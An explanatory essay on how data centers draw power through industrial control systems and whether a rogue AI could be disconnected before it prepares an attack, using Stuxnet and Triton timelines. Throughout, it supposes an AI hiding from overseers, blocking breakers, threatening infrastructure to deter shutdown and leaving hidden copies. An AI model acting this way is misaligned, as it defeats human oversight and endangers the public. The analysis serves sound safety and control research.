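# How long attacks on industrial control systems take to prepare, and how fast a rogue AI could be disconnected

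## Industrial control systems and the power supply of a data center

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and software that monitors and operates physical equipment, such as circuit breakers in a power grid, valves in a refinery or pumps in a waterworks. A data center depends on its utility's ICS to deliver electricity to the site, and on its own control systems to distribute that electricity and cool the machines.

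Industrial control systems matter to the debate over whether people could shut down a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and is outside their effective control. Such an AI would still need computers to run on, and people could stop those computers by cutting their power, cooling or network connection. One objection is that the AI might first break into the control systems that make the cut possible. A common reply is that past attacks on industrial equipment took months or years to prepare, while people can order a disconnection in minutes or hours. Assessing these arguments requires some knowledge of how control systems work and of the equipment that carries power from a transmission line to a rack of AI chips.

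### From the operator's screen to the breaker

The basic unit of any control system is a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, describes the loop in three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as current or temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command. A cycle takes milliseconds in some loops and minutes in others.

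Operators use a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to run equipment spread over a wide area. For example, an operator in a utility's control room may want to open a breaker in a substation forty miles away. She selects the breaker on the human-machine interface, the screen that displays the state of the system and accepts commands. A control server then sends the command over fiber, telephone line, radio or satellite to a controller in the substation. The controller is a small computer that runs the equipment on site, either a remote terminal unit (RTU) or a programmable logic controller (PLC). It signals the breaker to open, which stops the current.

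The measurement returns along the same path. A sensor registers that the current has fallen to zero, and the RTU holds the reading until the server next polls the substation. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of polling intervals, though urgent alarms can interrupt the cycle. The server stores the reading, and the screen shows the breaker as open. The operator relies on the screen, so anyone who can alter the readings on the way can make an open breaker look closed.

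A protective relay is a device in the substation that detects faults and trips the breaker on its own programming, without a command from the control room. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers used only to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. Staff can also work breakers or valves by hand on site, without the control network. This is called manual operation, and NIST advises owners to design systems that can fall back to it.

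### Office networks and plant networks

Operational technology (OT) means the networks and devices that run physical processes, as opposed to office information technology (IT). An office administrator can usually install a software fix and reboot, but a control engineer often can't, because the vendor and the plant both have to test the fix first and the plant may need to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, so old devices stay in service, some of them without encryption, error logs or password protection.

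Isolation once protected OT, which ran on proprietary equipment that connected to nothing else. Cheap Ethernet and ordinary operating systems have replaced much of that equipment, and companies have linked their plants to their offices for convenience. In one of NIST's example layouts, the corporate network connects to every control center, and technicians can log on to field sites remotely.

OT devices are often insecure, but attackers have difficulty reaching them and using them effectively. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, the best-known model of industrial attacks, published by the security training organization SANS, Assante and Lee (2015) argue that industrial networks are easier to defend than office networks if the owner has laid them out well. An intruder has to cross several layers of systems and sensors before touching a controller, and then has to know what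 to do with it. Connecting controllers directly to the internet, or putting safety systems on the same network as everything else, removes much of this advantage.

### The two stages of an industrial attack

"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps that lead up to a strike. Analysts at Lockheed Martin borrowed it in 2011 to describe intrusions into computer networks, and Assante and Lee extended it to industrial targets by adding a second stage.

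The first stage is an intrusion that any company might suffer. The attacker researches the target and picks a way in, perhaps a malicious document or a stolen password for remote access. Once inside, the attacker sets up a hidden channel for commands, often several in case defenders find one, and starts to explore. Companies keep much of the useful information about their engineering and operations on the office network, and suppliers hold some of it too. The stage ends when the attacker has broken the security of the control system.

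Many intruders stop after the first stage. Havex, a malware campaign, collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years but never led to a documented physical attack. Security specialists use the term pre-positioning for gaining hidden access to a network and keeping it for later use. An attacker can skip most or all of the first stage if the owner has left a controller open to the internet or a contractor has already lost the plans.

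In the second stage, the attacker uses their access to cause a physical effect. They develop a capability for the particular installation, test it, then deliver and execute it. Development normally happens on the attacker's own machines with stolen data, so defenders cannot see it. Testing requires systems with a similar or identical configuration, and for an ambitious attack the attacker may have to buy the same industrial hardware. Assante and Lee suggest that governments might notice unusual purchases of such hardware. They also expect a long gap between the stages in some campaigns, because development and testing take time.

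Attacks on industrial controllers take a lot of work, even though the devices are weak, because the same model does different work in different places. Its third output might open a breaker in one plant and start a pump in another, and local engineers choose the wiring, set points and safety limits. An attacker who knows only the model may be able to crash it, but can't predict what will happen next. To cause a specific effect, the attacker has to tailor the attack to the equipment and process of a single site. Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is the extreme case. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) reports that its code checked for exact software and specific equipment and terminated itself if either was missing. An intruder who doesn't know the site also risks detection, because a simple scan for devices on an industrial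 network can make communication cards fail, which may lead engineers to investigate.

How much an attacker needs to know about the site depends on the attack's aim. Assante and Lee consider simply disrupting a control system far easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, although even disruption needs some testing. An attacker could prevent a disconnection without destroying anything, by stopping the operators' commands from reaching the breaker. Assante and Lee call this denial of control, and it would last until someone went to the breaker and worked it by hand. The time needed to prepare the most elaborate sabotage on record may therefore be a poor guide to how long such an attack would take.

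### From the transmission line to the rack

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, places the large data centers now joining the grid in a class of customers that draw between 500 megawatts and 1.5 gigawatts per site. That much power has to come from the transmission system.

NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how power usually gets from the grid to a data center's servers. A line at more than 100,000 volts ends at a substation, where the main transformer lowers the voltage to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts. Medium-voltage switchgear, essentially a bank of large breakers, divides the supply among the parts of the site. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage to a few hundred volts for the server halls. For the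 last stretch, the trade site Electrical Engineering Portal lists distribution units, busways and panelboards, followed by the outlet strips in the racks.

This route has two kinds of backup. Diesel generators cover long outages, and an automatic transfer switch connects the site to them when the grid supply fails. The generators take more than five seconds to start and must then take on the load gradually. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system between the grid and the servers, supplies power in the meantime. Meier and colleagues give common battery runtimes of one to two minutes for very large "hyperscale" sites, five minutes for cloud and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes for those that serve financial customers.

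Data centers have backup power to keep servers running when the grid fails, which makes the servers harder to stop by cutting the grid. In July 2024, lightning disturbed the voltage on a transmission line in Virginia, and within a short time about 60 data centers stopped drawing roughly 1.5 gigawatts from the grid. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) explains that their UPS systems had counted three disturbances in a set period and moved the sites to backup generation, which kept them powered long after the fault had cleared.

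AI training centers often have less backup power than other data centers. A training run saves its state at intervals, so a power failure loses only the work since the last save, and Meier and colleagues report that such sites typically do without a UPS for their computing equipment. NERC reports that some have no backup for a large share of their load. Cutting the grid supply to such a site would stop the computing, but the model would remain in storage. Trained models also run in ordinary cloud facilities with backup batteries and generators, and a rogue AI could be in one of those instead.

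Batteries are also moving closer to the servers. In some newer designs, including one from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that standardizes data center hardware, each rack has its own battery unit. Others put power supplies and batteries in a "sidecar" cabinet beside the computing racks. A site built this way has no central battery room to isolate, because the stored energy is spread throughout the server halls.

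Disabling the cooling is another way to stop the machines. In most data centers, pumps, chillers and air handlers run on their own distribution circuits, with backup power for the parts essential to the servers. A building automation system, which is a form of OT, commonly controls such equipment. As racks approach a megawatt each, NERC expects them to depend mainly on liquid cooling, which needs working pumps.

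### Who controls each point

The online text *Power from the Grid* describes how regional grid operators in the United States coordinate reliability and run the wholesale markets, while utilities carry the electricity and deal with the customer. In other countries, a transmission system operator, such as Ireland's EirGrid, manages the grid. Uptime Institute (2026) describes these operators as the main party responsible for it. Past the substation, control depends on who owns the building and the equipment, and NERC distinguishes several arrangements. A hyperscale company owns the building and the servers. A hosting company also owns both, and rents out computing capacity. In a wholesale data center, the tenant owns the servers and sometimes the UPS.

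| Point on the path | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Transmission line | Utility, with the grid operator coordinating |
| Substation and main transformer | Utility or data center owner, depending on the site |
| On-site switchgear, transfer switches, generators | Data center operator |
| UPS batteries | Data center operator, tenant, or a mixture |
| Racks and servers | AI company if it owns them, otherwise the hosting company |

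An AI company may therefore control everything from the switchgear inward, or only the software it runs on rented machines. The person with the authority to order a shutdown may also be different from the person who operates the breakers.

The more control a company has over a data center's power supply, the less it knows about what the computers are doing. Idaho National Laboratory notes that utilities see only the total power a site draws at its connection point, not the batteries, generators or workloads behind it. The operator of a wholesale data center knows about the batteries and generators, but NERC says it does not know which computations its tenants are running. The company best placed to notice an AI misbehaving may therefore have to call someone else to cut the power.

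The rules also differ on either side of the connection point. NERC's mandatory standards apply to the companies on its compliance registry, but its guidance on large loads such as data centers is not binding. *What NERC's Emerging Large Load Guidance Means for Data Center Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the guidance may lead to changes in the registration criteria or the standards.

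Divided ownership both hinders and helps an attacker who wants to keep the machines running. The utility's SCADA system and the data center's are normally separate targets, each with its own equipment and layout, so breaking into one does not give an intruder control of the other. An attacker who had taken over the site's controls still could not prevent the utility from opening the line. At a site with full backup, however, opening the line would not shut the machines down, because the generators start automatically when the grid supply disappears. The people trying to shut the site down would also have to stop the generators and isolate the batteries, either through the site's control system or by hand.

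## The timing argument and its conditions

The optimistic argument about disconnection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rogue AI runs on machines in data centers, and people can stop or isolate those machines by cutting their power, cooling or network connection.
2. To prevent this, the AI would have to break into the control systems that carry out the cut.
3. Attacks on industrial control systems take months or years to prepare.
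4. People can order a disconnection in minutes or hours.
5. Therefore, people would disconnect the AI long before its attack was ready.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the two durations start at different times. The preparation time in premise 3 starts when the attacker begins work, but the disconnection time in premise 4 starts only when someone decides to act, which may be much later. An AI that had worked unobserved for two years might have its attack ready before anyone decided to disconnect it.

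### Four durations on one clock

A fair comparison needs four durations:

- Preparation time (P) runs from the start of work on an attack until it can produce the intended physical effect.
- Notice time (N) runs from the start of the same work until defenders know enough to consider a shutdown.
- Decision time (D) runs from notice until someone with authority orders the shutdown.
- Disconnection time (E) runs from the order until the machines have lost power or network access.

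The attack is ready in time if P < N + D + E. P and N start together, D starts when N ends, and E starts when D ends.

D and E are separate because different things slow them down. A breaker opens quickly, but the people authorized to order it opened may need to confer first. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a study of AI tools for investigating computer intrusions, says that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the time in a coordinated response.

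The inequality is an old idea in computer security. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, recalled in Times Higher Education how he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw. They reasoned that a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than defenders take to detect an attack and react to it. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns this rule into a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender, and illustrates it with a hijacking. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had taken over the plane and was heading for Geneva, so detection took no time. The Swiss Air Force still couldn't escort the plane, which landed at 6:02 a.m., because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

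### Three cases

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that an AI needs 270 days to prepare an attack, someone notices after 9 days, and the decision and disconnection together take one day. The machines lose power on day 10, 260 days before the attack would have been ready. To attack before then, the AI would have to finish preparing in under 10 days, more than 27 times faster. Leaving out the 9 days it takes to notice would overstate the margin tenfold, as 270 to 1 instead of 27 to 1.

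Suppose nobody notices anything until the attack takes effect. N is then at least as long as P, so the attack succeeds however fast the shutdown is. A site that can disconnect in one minute is no safer than one that needs a week, because nobody at either site would give the order in time. The AI could therefore take five years to prepare, or finish early and keep the attack ready through hidden access until someone tried to disconnect it.

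An AI might also start work on the control systems only after people notice it misbehaving in some other way. Preparation and the human response would then begin at the same moment, so N would be zero, and P would have to be shorter than D + E for the AI to finish in time. If shutdown took one day, the AI would have less than a day to do what took earlier attackers months or years. It would also have to find out that people had noticed it. The optimistic argument is most convincing here, because comparing months of preparation with hours of shutdown is right for an AI that starts from nothing.

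An AI could also do most of the work before anyone notices and the rest afterwards. To stop the attack, the shutdown must then take less time than the remaining work. Nuclear security engineers apply the same rule to fences and guards. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, states that guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. He uses the term "critical detection point" for the last point on the intruder's route where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. For the 270-day attack and the one-day shutdown, that point is day 269. An alarm on day 9 would leave 260 days to spare, while an alarm on the morning of day 270 would come too late.

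Real durations vary, so the side that is faster on average doesn't always win. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives a formula for a simple version of the race, in which the attack and its detection each have a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If the attack takes *a* on average, detection takes *d* on average, and the response always takes *m*, the defenders win with probability

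*a* / (*a* + *d*) × e^(−*m*/*a*)

In the paper's example, also invented, the attack takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. Defenders who can respond instantly win 83 percent of the time, but a 30-second response reduces this to 46 percent. Immediate detection would raise it only to 55 percent, because the response would still take 30 seconds.

If preparing an attack takes 270 days on average, noticing it takes 9, and responding takes one, the same formula gives the defenders about a 96 percent chance of acting in time. They fail in the other 4 percent of cases because some attacks finish unusually early and some go unnoticed for unusually long. The formula probably makes early finishes too common, because it assumes a constant chance of finishing each day, and a nine-month engineering project is unlikely to end in its first week. Long undetected intrusions are more plausible,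 so judging the defenders' chances requires knowing how long the slowest cases take to notice, as well as the average.

### What the attack would have to achieve

Some of the attacks used as evidence for premise 3 destroyed equipment or cut off customers' electricity. A rogue AI trying to stay switched on might have a different aim, and the preparation time depends on the aim.

The AI could try to stop operators from opening a breaker. Such disruption is easier than sabotage, so P may be much shorter than it was for Stuxnet. If the attack worked, someone would have to reach the breaker and open it by hand, which might add an hour to E at a staffed site and more at a remote substation. The AI would also have to block every other point where people could cut the supply.

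The AI could also threaten wider damage so that nobody gives the order to disconnect it. Such a threat lengthens D, possibly without limit. The AI could target the least protected waterworks or grid operator it can reach, which need not be the utility that supplies its data center. It might not even need a finished attack if officials believed it had one. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know the resulting harm will be manageable. He means harm from the shutdown itself, but the same reasoning applies to retaliation, and a region with backup water and power would be harder to blackmail. Making the threat also reveals that there is a rogue AI to shut down, so the AI can no longer gain time by staying hidden.

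The AI could also concentrate on hiding, which lengthens N. Hiding has no physical effect and may not involve industrial equipment, but it gives the AI time to prepare something else. Three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI that has escaped control, doubted that the timing of its activity would reliably reveal it. Software can work around the clock, but one of them expected a rogue AI to work only during the day, as a human intruder would.

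A rogue AI confined to its developer's data center would in one respect find it harder to hide than human attackers do, because they prepare on their own machines, while it would be working on computers that the developer may be monitoring. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. The company made this claim in hindsight, after overhauling the system because of the incident.

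### Why a blackout may harm the AI

Attackers who target a power grid usually want a blackout, but a rogue AI that caused one could shut itself down if the blackout reached its own data center and outlasted any backup power.

AI Impacts, a research group, makes a broader version of this point in a blog post about an AI that kills everyone at once. Such an AI would probably doom itself, according to the post, because people run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips, which last about five to seven years. An AI could learn to do all this without people, but it would have to practice first to be sure, and people would detect an AI learning to run its own grid more easily than one lying about its goals. AI Impacts concedes that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about its long-term survival. A reader objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties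 because it doesn't consider how the AI would try to solve them, and so misses obvious partial solutions.

The objection is fair about long-term independence, but an AI trying to get through the next week has a simpler problem. It needs electricity at its own site but not elsewhere, so it could use a distant blackout as a threat or to distract the people who would otherwise be looking for it. Near its own site, the AI would want to keep the breakers closed, while past grid attackers wanted them open. The time those attackers spent getting into a utility and learning its layout is still relevant, but the time they spent on the final step is weaker evidence because the AI would need a different final step.

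### Noticing an intrusion without noticing an AI

N ends when defenders know enough to consider shutting down an AI. A utility that finds an intruder in its network has not reached that point, because its engineers would probably suspect criminals or a foreign government and would have no particular reason to call an AI company. They would still lock the intruder out and change the passwords, which could delay the attack by weeks and so lengthen P, even though N has not ended.

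*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four crisis exercises on this problem that RAND, an American policy research institute, ran in 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the AI spread, but they could hardly do both. The organizers revealed that AI agents were behind the attack only in the second round, set a week later, and by then the agents had spread around the world.

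The week came from the script, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. More usefully, the players found several steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised. A government willing to do that could cut off a rogue AI before identifying it. But it would have to choose the right data centers and ask their owners to accept a costly interruption on suspicion alone.

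### Known sites and the dispute over the off switch

The inequality also assumes that the AI runs only at known sites. If there are several, E lasts until the last one loses power. If the AI also has a copy at an unknown site, E has no definite value, because nobody knows which breakers to open. That copy would keep running even after people had carried out every order.

Much of the published disagreement about the off switch is over whether this assumption holds. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take seriously the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they nevertheless call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is contained to data centers, although they give no timings. They think it would be much more difficult to shut down an AI that had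 spread across personal computers, and that tracking down its copies could be "effectively impossible". Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, and suggests that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself across whatever servers it could reach. The assumption can hold for a model running in several data centers as long as the developer has a complete list of them, but it fails if the model copies itself to machines outside that list. A large model needs more memory than an ordinary computer has, which limits where a working copy could run.

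Gruetzemacher treats data centers, networks and power as "survival dependencies" of an AI and recommends cutting them to contain it. But a stored copy needs far less infrastructure than a running one, and he warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to start again when the emergency measures end. The people in charge would then have to find and remove those copies before restoring service. Disconnection would still have given them time, which is the timing argument's only claim.

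Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people can disconnect a model running on known infrastructure. They object that the case for a simple off switch assumes people will identify the danger in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. N is too long if people identify the danger too late, and the assumption about known sites fails if they cannot trace it. The possibility of a greater hazard lengthens D, even without any threat from the AI. An operator with the legal right to switch off an AI service may still hesitate if hospitals, banks and logistics companies depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki identify ways a shutdown could fail, but they do not estimate how often these would occur or show that failure is likely.

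Some of the disagreement is about speed. Gruetzemacher thinks that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide what to do, and for accidental ones he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown could reduce D to almost nothing if the AI cannot tamper with it, but it would not affect N, because it acts only after something triggers it.

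## Stuxnet and Triton: years of preparation against one plant

The third premise of the timing argument is that attacks on industrial control systems take months or years to prepare. Much of the evidence for it comes from two operations. Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges of a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and Triton targeted the safety system of a petrochemical complex at Rabigh in Saudi Arabia. Security companies have analyzed both in detail, but analysts have had to infer every start date from code, server records and log files.

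### Stuxnet, 2005 to 2010

The first known version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in a rotor at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute. Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the centrifuges were an obsolete design whose rotors kept breaking, so Iran added the protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the system closed the valves around it so that the others could keep running. If the gas pressure then rose too far, an exhaust valve opened.

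The earliest trace of the project dates from 3 November 2005, when someone registered an internet address that the malware later contacted for updates. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, reports that the site posed as an advertising agency. Someone had plans by then, but they may have started earlier, or reserved the address long before they wrote the attack. The timestamps inside the code can't narrow this down, because most of them fall around 2001 and the analysts consider them unreliable.

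The malware that attacked the valves existed by 15 November 2007, when somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service. No antivirus company understood what it was. After infecting a controller, the malware waited until enrichment was running steadily, which in some cases took about 30 days. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and closed valves so that gas flowed into the cascades but could not leave. While the pressure rose, it replayed the recording so that the operators' screens showed the plant running normally. Each attack lasted up to about two hours, and then the cycle began again.

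The attackers must have known Natanz in great detail. Their code looked for the labels the plant's engineers had given individual valves and sensors, and it was written for 15 stages with a set number of centrifuges in each. Langner speculates that Iran designed the exhaust-valve system between 2003 and 2006. If he is right, the attackers could not have studied the finished design before then, and some of their preparation time reflects how long Iran took to build the target.

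The early version of Stuxnet spread only through project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so a person had to bring an infected file or laptop to the plant. *Extracting Defense Principles from Overlooked Details*, a retrospective by the Chinese security company Antiy, cites press reports that American and Israeli intelligence recruited a Dutch engineer, who carried the malware in on a USB stick in 2007.

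In June 2009 the attackers released a second version that changed the speed of the rotors instead of attacking the valves. It sped them up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, forcing them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Langner judges the earlier valve attack to be about ten times as complex. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) reports that the attackers compiled the new version into a runnable program on 22 June 2009 and that it infected its first target organization 12 hours later. The longest gap between compilation and first infection in the 2009 and 2010 attacks was 28 days.

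VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. According to Langner, the company found it almost by chance, because the attackers had made the new version far more conspicuous. This version copied itself between ordinary Windows computers, using several unpublished software flaws and stolen digital certificates, and by late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 machines. Nobody knew at first what it was for, and Symantec did not report that it could alter industrial controllers until 6 August, seven weeks after the discovery. Staff at Natanz do not seem to have noticed an attack before this. Antiy says that Iran at first treated the broken centrifuges as ordinary equipment failures.

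Stuxnet's valve attack was complete by November 2007, two years after the first trace of the project, an internet address. Its preparation time (P) ended there, but the notice time (N) continued for another two years and seven months, until the discovery. People who describe Stuxnet as a five-year project are counting the whole period from the first address to the discovery, about four years and seven months. If the valve attack worked, Stuxnet is a real instance of an attack that was ready well before anyone noticed it.

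### How much damage Stuxnet did

McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the valve attack succeeded, and they take the attackers' later switch to rotor speeds as a sign that it had not fully met their goals. Langner considers that possible but also suggests that somebody may simply have wanted to try something new. If the valve attack failed, Stuxnet was not ready until the summer of 2009 at the earliest, and P was more than three and a half years instead of two.

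The better-known claim of success is that the later version destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The estimate goes back to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, published in December 2010 by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The institute concluded that the loss of so many machines in a short period "could have resulted" from Stuxnet. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, but the institute judged that this level of breakage exceeded expectations.

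Later writers were less cautious. The antivirus company ESET wrote in 2017 that changes in rotor speed had destroyed approximately 1,000 centrifuges "according to published estimates", and Antiy states nearly 1,000 as fact. Langner, who is more careful, points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems international inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The institute's case is reasonable circumstantial evidence that the rotor attack did real damage, but it doesn't establish how many centrifuges the attack destroyed.

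### Triton, up to August 2017

The victim of Triton was Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, according to a 2019 investigation by E&E News, an energy news service. The plant's safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. Triton let an intruder read and rewrite the code in those controllers. With the controllers disabled, an intruder could have misused the plant's ordinary controls to cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

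Published accounts disagree about when the attackers got in, by as much as three years:

- Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, wrote for FireEye, the company whose Mandiant subsidiary investigated the intrusion. They report that the attackers were in the networks for almost a year before they reached the engineering workstation, the computer from which staff program the safety controllers. They give no calendar date, but the attackers were tampering with the controllers by June 2017, so they would have entered around the middle of 2016 or earlier.
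- The US Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), alleges that a programmer at a Russian defense ministry institute and his partners hacked the refinery between May and September 2017. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* adds that he first entered the office network in May.
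- Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, put the attackers inside the network since 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

The 2014 date is the weakest of the three. Miller and colleagues found tools that the group had built in 2014, including one with a start date of 28 April, but they say this date has no connection with the intrusion they observed and that many of the tools were several years older than the first break-in. The other two accounts are harder to reconcile. Prosecutors may have charged only what they could prove about one man and his partners. If so, his colleagues could already have been inside for months. Mandiant's staff worked on the victim's machines, so their figure is probably the better guide to the whole operation.

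The attackers started building their malware about a year before the first shutdown. Marina Krotofil, then an analyst at FireEye, told the Wall Street Journal that they first developed the code in June 2016 and must have begun the research months earlier (McMillan, *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*). On Mandiant's chronology, they were still working their way through the company's network while they built the malware.

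The attackers installed an early version of Triton in June 2017. The safety system caught a fault within minutes and shut down part of the plant. The plant's operator took this first warning for a controller fault and had Schneider Electric examine the controller, but Schneider found nothing wrong. Julian Gutmanis, who later helped to investigate, calls that examination insufficient and says it gave the attackers another two months. Schneider replies that its staff were not on site in June, although E&E News reports that they ran tests there. Schneider also says that disconnecting the controller from power had erased its memory, so nobody could have found the malware by then.

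The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, according to E&E News, though Dark Reading dates it to 7 August. The attackers had installed an updated version of their malware, which spread to other controllers within hours before it too caused a fault. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens. This time they searched more widely and found suspicious traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the plant, then discovered Triton, which had infected six controllers.

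Nobody knows exactly what went wrong for the attackers. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a failed check of the controller's code. Dragoni, Krotofil and Carcano, who presented a technical study of Triton in 2018, suggest, as one possibility, that the malware mishandled the several processors that run inside each controller and check one another. In any case, the attackers' own mistake exposed the operation, because without it the plant would have had no shutdown to investigate.

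The intrusion continued even after it was discovered. Petro Rabigh changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, but the attackers had altered phone numbers in the company's records to receive the codes themselves. Prosecutors allege that the attackers were back in the office network several weeks after the August shutdown, looking for information on how the refinery had responded.

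### Where the time went

Dividing the two histories into stages shows how little of the total anyone has measured.

| Stage | Stuxnet | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Unknown for the valve version; 12 hours to 28 days from compiling to first infection in 2009–2010 | Almost a year to the workstation (Miller and colleagues), or under two months to the first controller (US prosecutors) |
| Studying the target | Unknown, but complete for the valve version by November 2007 | Began some months before June 2016, by Krotofil's estimate |
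| Building | Part of a cycle that Symantec guessed at six months | About a year from first code to first use in the plant |
| Testing | Unknown | Unknown before June 2017; then five to nine weeks between the two shutdowns, partly spent on revision |
| Waiting | Up to about 30 days before an attack, for steady operation | Unknown |

The six-month figure in the table is Symantec's guess about the 2009 version. It comes from a scenario that the company labeled as speculation, which also estimated five to ten core developers, not counting managers and testers. Symantec also reasoned that the developers would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment to test their code. That is very likely, given how precisely the code fits Natanz, but it is inferred from the finished code. The forensic reports contain no evidence of such a test site or of how long anyone spent there.

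Triton's builders may not have tested it enough. A program that trips the plant within minutes has probably not run for long on an accurate copy of that plant, so they may have used the refinery itself as the test site. Dragoni and colleagues later ran the malware in their own laboratory on a controller of the same make and model. They started with the attackers' code, and they note that working out the controllers' private communication protocol from scratch would take considerable time.

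They also found that Triton lacked its last part. It could open the controller to further instructions, but investigators have never recovered any that would cause physical damage. Miller and colleagues add that the attackers had access to the system that runs the ordinary process but did not use it to learn how the plant works. The attackers either kept that knowledge elsewhere or had not yet acquired it. If they had not yet acquired it, their preparation was unfinished when Triton was discovered, and its full length is unknown.

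### Time taken and time needed

Stuxnet and Triton show how long two groups took to prepare, but Premise 3 depends on how fast an attacker *could* prepare. Both groups had reasons to go slowly. Miller and colleagues write that the life of a sophisticated industrial attack is "often measured in years", which is almost the exact wording of the premise. Part of that time is spent tailoring the attack to the plant. But the states behind such attacks may also want to hold one in reserve for a future crisis, which adds years of pre-positioning in which nothing needs to be built.

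Secrecy also slowed both operations. The Triton group accessed the safety controllers outside working hours, when fewer people were there to react to an alarm. At Natanz, the valve attack code monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the damage became too obvious. Langner points out that the attackers could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers chose instead to wear out the rotors so that they would fail early, apparently on their own.

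An attacker who needed to succeed only once could skip much of this preparation. A rogue AI that expected to lose power the next day would have no reason to disguise the damage or plan for months of repeated use, though it would still have to break in and learn what the equipment does. The time taken by some individual steps also suggests that a hurried team could move faster. If US prosecutors have the dates right, the Triton group got from the office network into a safety controller in less than two months, using malware it had already been developing for a year. It then took at most nine weeks to produce and install a revised version.

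Stuxnet's creators also had to invent their methods, which later attackers can copy. Langner argues that although Stuxnet's details were specific to Natanz, its tactics are generic and could threaten other targets, and that a copycat would not need the resources of a state. Dragoni and colleagues likewise describe Triton's published code as a playbook for other attackers. Neither source estimates how much time copying would save, which is a separate question from how much time AI could save. Still, later attacks of the same kind will probably need less preparation than the first.

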